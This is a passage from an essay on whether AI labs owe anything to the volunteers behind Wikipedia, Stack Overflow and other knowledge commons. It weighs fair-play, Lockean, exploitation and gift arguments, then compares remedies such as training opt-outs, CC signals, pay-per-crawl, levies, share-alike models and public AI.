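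By that test, training serves one of Wikipedia's purposes well and another badly. A chatbot spreads knowledge widely, but Wikipedia also expects writers to show their sources so that readers can check and correct their work. Netha Hussain, the physician on the Wikimania 2026 panel, said it scared her a little that AI repeats what she writes without showing her citations (transcript on archive.tw, 2026). Scientists on arXiv similarly expect authors to cite the papers they build on. Noroozian and colleagues complain more generally that AI developers take material out of context without necessarily upholding the values of the communities that made it.

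Contextual integrity therefore gives contributors a good argument for credit and traceable sources. It gives them a much weaker one against training as such.

### Fair play

In 1955, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that when people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict their freedom, those who benefit owe them similar restraint, whether or not anyone consented to this duty. John Rawls developed this into a principle of fair play, under which a person who voluntarily accepts the benefits of a fair cooperative scheme must do a share of the work.

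Wikipedia looks like such a scheme. Its editors accept tedious rules about sources and neutrality and spend evenings removing vandalism. The labs have benefited enormously from the result.

Robert Nozick attacked the principle of fairness in 1974 with the example of a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system. Each of your neighbours spends a day playing records and telling stories over it, and you enjoy listening from your window. After some months your turn comes. Nozick thought you had no duty to give up a day, because people can't oblige you to repay them by giving you benefits you never asked for.

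This doesn't excuse the labs. Later philosophers, notably A. John Simmons, distinguished between merely receiving a benefit and accepting it. The labs deliberately accepted the benefit of Wikipedia when they chose it as training text, downloaded it and cleaned it.

A better answer for the labs than Nozick's is that Wikipedia doesn't require its users to give anything back. A student who looks up the French Revolution every week for a year also seeks the benefit, and almost nobody thinks the student has to edit an article in return. If fair play requires people to follow the scheme's rules, and those rules let everyone read for free, then a lab that never gives anything back has done no more wrong than the student.

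A student who reads Wikipedia costs it almost nothing, and may one day correct an error or donate. An AI lab's crawlers use expensive server capacity, and its chatbot may draw readers away from the site. Wikipedia can let people use it freely because most of them take little and some give back. A company that relies on this arrangement while weakening it is free-riding in a way the student isn't.

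Fair play therefore supports a duty to respect the commons' own rules and to cover the costs one creates. It doesn't support a claim to a share of the labs' profits, because those rules never required successful users to share theirs. A publisher that made a fortune from printed copies of Wikipedia would have had to provide attribution and keep the same licence, but would not have owed a royalty. Individual editors' intentions matter to this argument only because those intentions helped to shape the rules.

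### Whether the labs left enough for others

John Locke held that people can make part of the common world their own by working on it, provided there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others." An AI lab seems to meet this condition easily, because copying an article does not remove it from the commons the way fencing a field removes land.

However, a knowledge commons also includes the people who maintain it, and they can leave. The old answers on Stack Overflow are all still there, but far fewer people are there to answer new questions. Whether this breaks Locke's condition depends on what one compares it with. Nozick, who revived the condition in the same 1974 book, asked whether the appropriation leaves others worse off overall than they would have been without it. Most programmers can now get a good answer from a free chatbot in seconds, so by this standard they have probably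 gained. Someone who can't use the chatbots, perhaps because no lab offers them in their country, may have lost a place to ask questions and received nothing in exchange.

Nozick also excluded losses from ordinary competition. If I gather materials, make what you sell and take some of your customers, I haven't violated the condition. Labs could say that this describes their relationship with Stack Overflow exactly. But the competitor in Nozick's example doesn't make the product out of the rival's work. Stack Overflow's contributors had let others build on their work, though, so whether this difference matters depends mostly on the dispute about consent.

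Locke's condition best supports complaints about particular harms, such as overloaded servers or a community whose members have left. It also protects people who never contributed, since they too can lose a commons.

### Exploitation when both sides gain

Many contributors have gained from AI, but that doesn't rule out exploitation. In his 1996 book *Exploitation*, the political philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a deal can benefit both sides, with both agreeing to it, and still be exploitative because one side takes an unfair share. In an English case from 1903, a tug's master offered to help two ships in danger for "£1,000 or no rope". Paying was better than sinking, but the court thought the price unfair and cut it to £200.

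On this view, a programmer who loves using Copilot could still have a grievance about the terms on which GitHub got the code, because how the two sides divided the gain matters more than its total size.

Wertheimer suggested judging whether a division of the gains is fair by comparing the actual price with the one a competitive market would produce. This test is awkward for critics of the labs because it suggests that the labs hardly underpaid. Copying text costs almost nothing, and a lab can usually find similar text elsewhere, so the competitive price of one openly licensed answer might be close to zero.

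Critics could object that a market price is the wrong measure for work that people deliberately kept out of the market, but they would then need another account of a fair share, and appeals to exploitation rarely include one. Competition would push the price of hosting and fast delivery towards their cost, which is well above zero. Wertheimer's test therefore supports the hosts' demand that heavy users pay for the service more clearly than it supports payments to contributors.

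It also matters that most contributors never made a deal with a lab. They gave their work to everyone, and the labs were among those who took it. Wertheimer's account fits GitHub and Stack Overflow better, because those companies set terms for their users and then sold products or data made from what the users posted.

### What ignoring intentions does to future contributions

A consequentialist judges an action by its results, and would count contributors' intentions only if ignoring them made the world worse. The most likely harm is that people who feel used will stop contributing. The steep drop in activity on Stack Overflow is poor evidence for this, because most users seem to have left for a more convenient tool rather than in protest.

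Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, found a better test at Unsplash, a site where photographers share pictures that almost anyone may use for free. In August 2020 Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 nature photos and explicitly allowed companies to train AI on it. A database query picked the photos in no meaningful order from those that staff had already featured on the site, so chance largely determined which eligible photos were included.

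Photographers with work in the dataset left Unsplash at a higher rate than others, and those who stayed on the site uploaded about 40% less each month. People with several photos in the dataset cut back almost twice as much as people with one. These photographers didn't change how much they posted on Instagram, so they hadn't simply lost interest in photography. Peukert and colleagues roughly estimate that releasing the whole catalogue this way would have halved the flow of new pictures.

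Image generators couldn't yet replace these photographers in 2020, so something else must have caused the early reaction, plausibly dislike of the new use. The effect grew once good image generators became widely known, which suggests fear of competition mattered too. Professionals and successful photographers reacted most strongly. Wikipedia's editors don't sell encyclopedia articles, so they may care less about competition, and the 40% figure probably doesn't apply to them.

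In *Wait, not like that*, the writer and Wikipedia editor Molly White describes the dismay of people who release work freely and then find a company using it in a way they hate. White worries about their reaction, because they often turn to stricter licences, paywalls or registration forms, which keep out ordinary readers. White asks whether it matters if a child learns how compound interest works from Wikipedia or from ChatGPT, and sees the real danger as AI companies exhausting the projects they depend on.

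The consequentialist view has the advantage of being testable, but some of its implications are ugly. It gives the most weight to contributors who threaten to quit and none to those who have died or are too loyal to leave. It could even justify secrecy, because photographers who never learn about a dataset won't stop uploading. A consequentialist can reply that secrets come out and that the loss of trust is worse when they do. That is often true, but the argument for honesty then depends on the chance of getting caught.

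### A gift and its limits

At Wikimania 2026, the panel debated whether contributors are owed anything. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, described a small AI assistant that runs on a laptop and ends each reading session by returning something to the sources it used. The moderator asked whether Wikimedia could enforce a rule that any agent that reads the commons must contribute an edit.

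Chris Albon, who directs machine learning at the Wikimedia Foundation, said that AI agents could hypothetically be required to give something back, but that he wouldn't want that. He called everything volunteers do "a gift to society" and "not an exchange back and forth". He wanted it to reach as many people as possible, including those whose agents couldn't give something back, though he said this didn't mean letting large companies overload the servers. Tang agreed that a gift stops being a gift once someone enforces a return, and wanted agents to show their users how to contribute without punishing those who didn't.

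Ilario Valdelli, who co-wrote the Swiss white paper, also called the commons a gift but said it had a limit. He compared it to a spring from which anyone may drink, until somebody diverts the water to cool a data centre. Valdelli gives his knowledge away partly to set an example he hopes others will follow, but he too said giving back was "not mandatory".

Albon accepts limits on damage, and Valdelli doesn't want to force anyone to reciprocate. They mainly disagree about whether a company that takes a lot and returns nothing deserves criticism even if it breaks no rule. Albon emphasises access in his answer, while Valdelli thinks such use can turn a gift into extraction.

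Valdelli's comparison is only partly convincing, because copying an article doesn't use it up the way cooling a data centre uses up drinking water. It works better for servers and volunteers' time, which do run short. Albon's comparison is incomplete too, because Wikipedia's gift comes with conditions about credit and share-alike, and a company can accept the gift without honouring them. *Commons Captured* (2026) goes further and reads share-alike as a promise that anyone could use Wikipedia but no one could capture it. That was certainly one purpose of copyleft, though the share-alike condition may not apply to models.

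Gifts also create expectations in ordinary life without anyone enforcing them. The anthropologist Marcel Mauss argued in 1925 that in many societies people who receive a gift must return one eventually or lose standing. A guest who comes to dinner every week for years, never brings anything and then opens a restaurant with the host's recipes hasn't stolen anything, but the host may stop inviting the guest, and most people would sympathise with the host. This seems the best way to understand the volunteers who are angry at the labs for using their work without giving enough back, but who wouldn't sue them.

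### Whose intention counts

Albon and Valdelli work for Wikimedia organisations, and neither can speak for the people who wrote the articles. The Signpost points out that individual editors hold the copyright. A popular article may have thousands of editors. Some edited anonymously, some have died, and many changed a few words and never returned.

If every author had a veto, one person could block a use that all the others wanted. Nobody could separate that person's sentences from the rest, because later editors have rewritten them. A majority vote would overrule people about their own work, and nobody could find the former editors to count their votes. Noroozian and colleagues note a similar problem with payment, since no single owner exists to receive it.

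Contributors to an article have different private reasons, but they all contributed under the same public terms, and each could rely on the others having done so. This is a good reason to give those terms more weight than anyone's unstated hopes. It also makes it more serious when a lab disregards the terms, since the request for credit is one of the few things that every contributor agreed to.

Communities can also form an intention together. In 2009 Wikimedia's editors voted on whether to replace Wikipedia's original licence with the Creative Commons one it uses now. About 17,500 people took part, and three quarters were in favour. The change applied to everything on the site, including the work of people who had left. This was legitimate because the original licence allowed its publisher to issue later versions, and one of those versions permitted the switch.

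Editors have started to vote on AI as well. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) reports that a clear majority supported strict limits on AI-generated content in February 2026. The next month, the English Wikipedia banned text written by language models. Neither vote addressed whether labs may train on Wikipedia. A vote about training couldn't revoke the licence, but it would show labs what current editors want, which nobody can now say with confidence.

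An individual can also express a wish without changing the licence. White publishes a website about cryptocurrency under a licence that allows any use with credit, and separately asks people not to use it in crypto projects. Someone who ignores the request breaks no rule, but can't claim to have been unaware of it. White also warns against turning every such wish into a licence condition, because no licence could exclude every use that somebody dislikes and still be open.

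### When contributors change their minds

A contributor who regrets an open licence can't fairly take it back from everyone, because other people have relied on it. A hospital may run software that includes the contributor's code, and a teacher may have built a course around the contributor's text. The same reasoning applies to the answers that Stack Overflow's protesters tried to delete.

A lab that hasn't started training is in a different position, because it hasn't relied on anything yet and could leave out one person's work with almost no loss. Biobanks make roughly the same distinction. Donors can usually withdraw a sample from future research, but they can't make scientists undo a finished study. Before training, BigCode similarly removed the repositories of people who had opted out. This didn't always work, because anyone may copy openly licensed code, and Hughes and colleagues found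 that such copies were hard to track down.

A contributor's regret therefore seems a good reason for a developer to leave their work out of the next model, as long as withdrawing it doesn't damage what others made. A programmer who withdraws a small repository is mostly withdrawing their own work, but a Wikipedia editor who withdrew their edits would leave gaps in articles that other volunteers helped write and may be glad to have a model learn from.

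## Ways to return value to the commons

A lab that leaves a contributor's work out of its next model gives nothing back. The Wikimedia Foundation still has to pay for its servers, and Stack Overflow still has few people answering questions. Campaigners, researchers and companies have proposed ways to return money, credit, readers or the models themselves, but two obstacles limit most of these proposals.

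### Old copies and missing owners

Open licences such as Wikipedia's are irrevocable. An author can publish the next version on new terms, but anyone who has the old version may keep using and sharing it, so labs could still train on today's Wikipedia articles if the site adopted a stricter licence. Released models are even harder to recall. Noroozian and colleagues warn that once a developer has published a model's weights, removing someone's work from the model is no longer an effective remedy. New conditions can therefore apply only to new text or to the service that delivers the text.

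Hosts can't freely add conditions to new text either. Creative Commons licences forbid anyone who passes on a work from adding terms that restrict what the recipient may do with it. This applies to the Wikimedia Foundation too, because the editors own the articles.

The other obstacle is that a commons has no single owner to pay. Money goes to the host first, since the host has a bank account and can sign a contract, and contributors may never receive any of it. They may also object to how the host earns it. In 2002 many editors of the Spanish Wikipedia left because they feared it would carry advertising, and they copied its articles to a rival encyclopedia.

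Contributors could form a body to act for them. Garrido-Merchán describes data trusts, in which a trustee must manage pooled data in the contributors' interests, and data cooperatives, which members own much as credit union members own their credit union. No such body appears to represent Wikipedia's editors or the programmers on GitHub.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | What enforces it | Stage in late 2026 | Likely effect on the gap between large and small developers |
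|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training opt-out | nobody | nobody, though websites gain a choice | companies' promises, with some support from EU law | four large companies plan to honour it | widens it |
| CC signals | developers who want bulk access | hosts | contract | test version due in early 2027 | depends on who is exempt |
| Pay-per-crawl | operators of crawlers | website owners | blocking by the network | launched as a private trial in July 2025 | widens it |
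| Levy on AI services | AI companies and perhaps their customers | a fund for information producers | tax law | proposal | narrows it if small companies are exempt |
| Share-alike for models | developers, by releasing their models | anyone able to run them | copyright or contract | no frontier lab follows it | narrows it if large labs can't avoid it |
| Data withholding | labs, through worse models | contributors, if the labs give in | collective refusal | simulations and scattered protests | small, unless contributors also help a rival |
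| Public AI | governments and donors | the public | public ownership | working models, but none at the frontier | narrows it |

### A shared way to refuse training

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has been working for nearly two years on a way for websites to state in robots.txt what AI developers may do with their pages. Its working group is defining terms such as "AI training" and "search", but it isn't building any means of enforcement. Notes from an IETF meeting in March 2026 record that a final call for comments had failed to produce agreement. The August draft of the definitions, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), still carried a warning that it didn't reflect the group's consensus.

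The large companies then acted before the group did. On 30 October, Kevin Kelley, an Anthropic employee, published a simpler scheme in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. A site now has to name each crawler it wants to refuse and update the list whenever a new one appears. Under Kelley's proposal, it would write a single entry that refuses training by all of them. Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all plan to support the scheme. It has no official status at the IETF, but Cooper thinks support from these four companies could make it the standard in practice.

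specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* gives Microsoft's start date as 1 February 2027 and says that Google intends to follow early in the year. Site owners will have to be careful, because a general instruction to all crawlers to stay away doesn't count as refusing training.

Companies in most countries have no obligation to honour the scheme. In the EU, most of the largest AI developers have signed a code of practice that commits them to respect machine-readable preferences, so breaking that commitment could have consequences there.

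The opt-out is useful to a newspaper but does little for a commons. It brings in no money, and it covers only training, so it doesn't affect retrieval by chatbots and search summaries. Cooper notes that the companies could have offered a separate choice about search and didn't. The opt-out also applies equally to OpenAI and a university, so a site that uses it to refuse commercial labs will also refuse future models like Apertus. The labs keep whatever they collected earlier.

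### Creative Commons changes its approach

In June 2025 Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes the licences, proposed a similar idea called CC signals, a set of requests that anyone sharing a collection could attach to it. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the draft let sharers ask an AI developer for money or help in kind, either for themselves or for the wider community the developer was benefiting from. In the launch announcement, Creative Commons' general counsel, Sarah Hinchliff Pearson, called a single preference "inconsequential in the machine age", but the organisation hoped that developers would comply if enough people asked together.

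*Update on CC Signals* (2026) reports that the people Creative Commons consulted consistently held that signals without enforcement don't shift power. Creative Commons also considered rewriting its licences and decided against it. The licences cover only what copyright covers, so a condition on AI training would have no effect wherever the law already allows training. People who rely on the licences also need them to mean the same thing everywhere.

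CC signals has since become a standard contract. Harris (2026) explains in *Advancing CC Signals* that an organisation would use it when offering bulk access to a collection, such as a dataset download. A contract can bind a developer even where copyright doesn't, because the developer agrees to it in exchange for something. Representatives of the Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press and the Munch Museum were among those who discussed the design in Chicago in November. Creative Commons first planned a test version for November 2025 but now expects one in early 2027.

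A standard contract would bind only those who sign it. A lab that gets the same text from Common Crawl or an old download would owe nothing, so a host would have to offer something better than the free copy, such as fresh data in a convenient format. Wikimedia Enterprise already sells this but has little leverage over price. A standard contract would help smaller hosts that can't afford to write their own, but it wouldn't give them much more bargaining power.

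Credit may be harder to secure than money. Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) argued in May that attribution must become a requirement, and blamed its absence on how developers chose to design their models. By November, Harris accepted that nobody can generally trace a current model's answer to a particular training source. A system that retrieves pages can identify which ones it used, so demanding credit from its developers is much more realistic.

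### Charging crawlers at the door

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, can block crawlers, which robots.txt can't do. In July 2025 it launched pay-per-crawl, which lets a site owner set a price per page. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's server returns the price and a code meaning "payment required". If the crawler's operator accepts, the server delivers the page, and Cloudflare collects the payment and passes it to the site.

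There is no standard price for bot access, but at a tenth of a cent per page view, the 88 billion views that bots made on Wikimedia's sites in 2025 would have cost $88 million, about ten times what Wikimedia Enterprise earned in 2024–25. Few labs would have paid, since they can download the articles for free.

An archive would struggle to pay the same price. Common Crawl's September 2026 release contains 2.17 billion pages, which would have cost $2.17 million at a tenth of a cent per page. That is more than Common Crawl's total revenue in 2024, while OpenAI takes in that much in about half an hour. Site owners can let chosen crawlers in free, but the publishers keenest to charge have also asked Common Crawl to delete their work, so they probably won't exempt it.

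Google has a further advantage because it uses the same crawler to collect pages for search and for AI. A site can ask Google not to train its Gemini models on a page, but Cloudflare can't block or charge for the crawler's AI use without also affecting search. Commenting on Cloudflare's latest rules for sites that block training, the programmer Simon Willison complained that this puts other developers at a disadvantage (Willison, 2026). A start-up's crawler brings a site no readers, so the site loses no readers by charging it.

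Charging crawlers also requires identifying them. The IETF draft proposal *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) warns that identifying every bot could harm the open web, even though it helps sites stop bots that misbehave. A large company can easily register its crawler, but a journalist investigating a government website may not want to register one.

### A levy on AI services

A levy could raise money even from a lab that already has all the text it needs. In *Beyond AI and Copyright* (2025), a paper for Open Future, Paul Keller proposed a levy on AI services that would fund people and organisations that produce information. In a passage that Tarkowski and Valdelli quote, he argues that people increasingly use AI systems instead of the original sources, which then lose the readers and income that sustain new work.

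If the harm comes from replacing sources, it makes sense to put a levy on the service that replaces them, whether or not a court decides that training needed permission. The levy doesn't require anyone to prove which text a model was trained on or to revoke any licence.

At their third-quarter pace, even 1% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue would come to roughly $1.1 billion a year, about five times the Wikimedia Foundation's annual income. Each contributor would still receive little. Split equally among GitHub's more than 100 million users, most of whom have never maintained a project that anyone else uses, the money would come to less than $11 each.

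A fund would therefore have to choose whom to support, which is the weakest part of the idea. Germany has charged a levy on recording equipment since 1965 to compensate authors and musicians for private copying, and collecting societies divide the money among their members. Those societies know who their members are and roughly how popular their work is, but Wikipedia's editors are often anonymous. A government that picks which information producers to fund could also favour the ones it likes.

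Khattar and Kostakis suggest a different charge, a "commons levy" on heavy commercial use of sites such as Wikipedia. They would reserve some of the money for smaller language editions and supporting contributors, and cap any one company's share of the budget. They favour long-term obligations because donations are unreliable. OpenSSL, a security library used across much of the internet, was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when a serious bug came to light in 2014. Their levy would apply to what a company takes from now on, while Keller's would also cover the use of old copies.

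A levy on revenue could exempt small developers. France's digital services tax, for example, applies only to companies with worldwide digital revenue above €750 million. But the United States has threatened tariffs over such taxes and would probably object to a levy that fell mostly on American labs. No country appears to have adopted Keller's levy.

### Making models share alike

Some people would prefer that AI developers share their models rather than pay money. Under a share-alike rule for AI, a developer that trained on shared work would have to share the resulting model. The 2025 draft of CC signals included a version of this rule that allowed a file to be used only in open models. SiliconANGLE reports that the person sharing the file could demand open weights, or both open weights and the tools that produced the model. Software Heritage's conditions for code similarly require developers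 to release their models.

A commons could license its text on the condition that labs openly release any model trained on it. Smaller developers could then build on a frontier model without repeating its training, and nobody would have to decide whom to pay. But the condition would not bind labs where the law allows training without a licence. Elsewhere, a lab could usually leave the text out without losing much, unless many commons adopted the same condition together.

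Share-alike licences can also conflict with each other. The Linux kernel's licence requires adapted versions to stay under version 2 of the GPL. Wikipedia's licence requires adapted versions to use the same licence or a compatible one, and version 2 of the GPL isn't compatible. If both licences applied to a model trained on both works, no developer could comply with both, even one that wanted to give its model away.

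Another approach is to ask more of wealthier users. Under the NOODL licence, users in developing countries can reuse data on easy terms, while others are asked to share the benefits. Creative Commons mentions it as an attempt to rebalance power for marginalised language communities. The licence suits new collections better than old ones, since a lab would find it hard to replace an African-language dataset that exists nowhere else.

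### Withholding data together

Contributors could also refuse to supply new data until the labs offer something in return. In a 2021 paper on "data leverage", Nicholas Vincent, Hanlin Li and colleagues describe three ways people can apply pressure. They can withhold or delete their data, corrupt it, or give it to a competitor they prefer. Vincent had earlier simulated strikes against film recommendation systems and found that a strike could noticeably worsen the recommendations if enough users took part.

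Language models are harder to damage this way. By the Chinchilla formula, withholding a tenth of a 2-trillion-token dataset would raise a model's loss by only about 0.004, and withholding half would raise it by 0.03. A strike by the few people who understand a new programming language could do more damage than these averages suggest. But it would also deprive other programmers of the strikers' help, and the labs would still have every answer the strikers had already posted.

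Striking also has drawbacks for the strikers, such as the suspensions protesters received at Stack Overflow, while people who don't take part share in any gains. Vincent, Matthew Prewitt and Li argued in 2025 that information producers should bargain collectively, as workers do through a union. Publishers and other businesses may need an exemption from competition law before they can set prices together.

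Giving data to a competitor seems more promising because it leaves the commons open. Proton's users can share feedback with the Apertus team, which is an early example. If enough people did this, a public project could get some of the private data that now gives the largest labs an advantage.

### Public models and Wikimedia's 2030 mission

Tarkowski and Valdelli propose that Wikimedia help build an alternative to the AI labs. By 2030, the movement would work with public developers to run AI tools that people use to read and add to the commons. These tools would send readers back to Wikipedia, where some might edit or donate. Any AI system that relied heavily on the commons would have to credit it and help sustain it.

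One way to return value to the commons is through public AI, meaning systems that are open to everyone, serve public goals and answer to democratic institutions. Governments have begun to pay for parts of it. The Swiss government funded the Apertus language model, and Garrido-Merchán lists public computing schemes in the United States and Europe. These projects don't depend on revoking a licence or finding thousands of contributors, and they can help universities and small companies directly.

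Money is the main difficulty. Tarkowski and Valdelli say the mission needs a state-of-the-art public model and accept that Wikimedia can't build one alone. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power in the third quarter of 2026, more than 45 times the Wikimedia Foundation's annual income. Tarkowski and Valdelli suggest that Wikimedia's endowment provide the first funds and that partners share the later costs. So far the mission is a proposal in a white paper, and the next steps are to form a coalition and raise the money.

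A reading assistant can be useful without being a frontier model. An open-weight model that looks up Wikipedia articles could answer many questions and show its sources. Persuading people to use it would be harder than building it, since ChatGPT is already on their phones.

Tarkowski and Valdelli also suggest a return that would cost AI companies much less. The companies could tell Wikimedia what people ask about, which answers they rate badly and where the articles seem thin. Editors would then know where their work was most needed. The companies wouldn't need to decide what an article was worth, though they would have to protect their users' privacy.

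### The case for leaving reuse free

Many people in the open movement reject conditions on principle. They released their work so that anyone could use it, and see little difference between a company that trains a model and one that prints an encyclopedia. Creative Commons reports that some regard any tool for controlling AI uses beyond copyright as "a betrayal", while others think them essential. Its *25 Years of Partnership* (2026) adds that views vary widely even among longtime campaigners for openness.

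Critics of restrictions on automated access also object that a rule aimed at OpenAI can easily stop journalists, security researchers and the Internet Archive first, because they have neither lawyers to negotiate an exception nor money to pay. Noble (2026), in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that automated access helps journalists report the news and researchers find security flaws. The Internet Archive needs it to preserve old pages.

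There is already some evidence that restrictions on access and reuse can hurt human users. Creative Commons says that news publishers' defences against bots have hindered archiving, and that X's decision to charge for its data hurt researchers. It also criticises the Association for Computing Machinery, a scholarly society and publisher, for recommending a licence that forbids commercial use and adaptation. *Keeping the Internet Human* (Hollich, 2026) warns that stricter licences hinder human reusers while doing little to keep AI developers out.

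Supporters of conditions answer that the status quo won't keep the web open either. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use and Protect the Commons* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) argues that rightsholders are already blocking crawlers and signing exclusive deals because the old exchange of content for visitors has broken down. On this view, a museum might accept a modest condition as enough reason to keep its collection online instead of taking it down. That is plausible for hosts that can't afford their traffic, but it doesn't justify charging for text that costs almost nothing to deliver.

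The practical objection applies most strongly to opt-outs and crawling fees, because they restrict access. It barely applies to a levy on large AI companies or a publicly funded model, since neither stops anyone from reading or copying. Someone who sees free reuse as the whole purpose of the commons could still oppose the levy because it demands payment for something that was given freely.

Creative Commons hopes to meet the objection by exempting research, preservation and other public-interest uses from its new contract, but deciding who qualifies is difficult. Common Crawl, for example, serves both researchers and AI labs. If the exemption covers it, commercial developers can get the text there without accepting any conditions, but if it doesn't, universities will lose access too.
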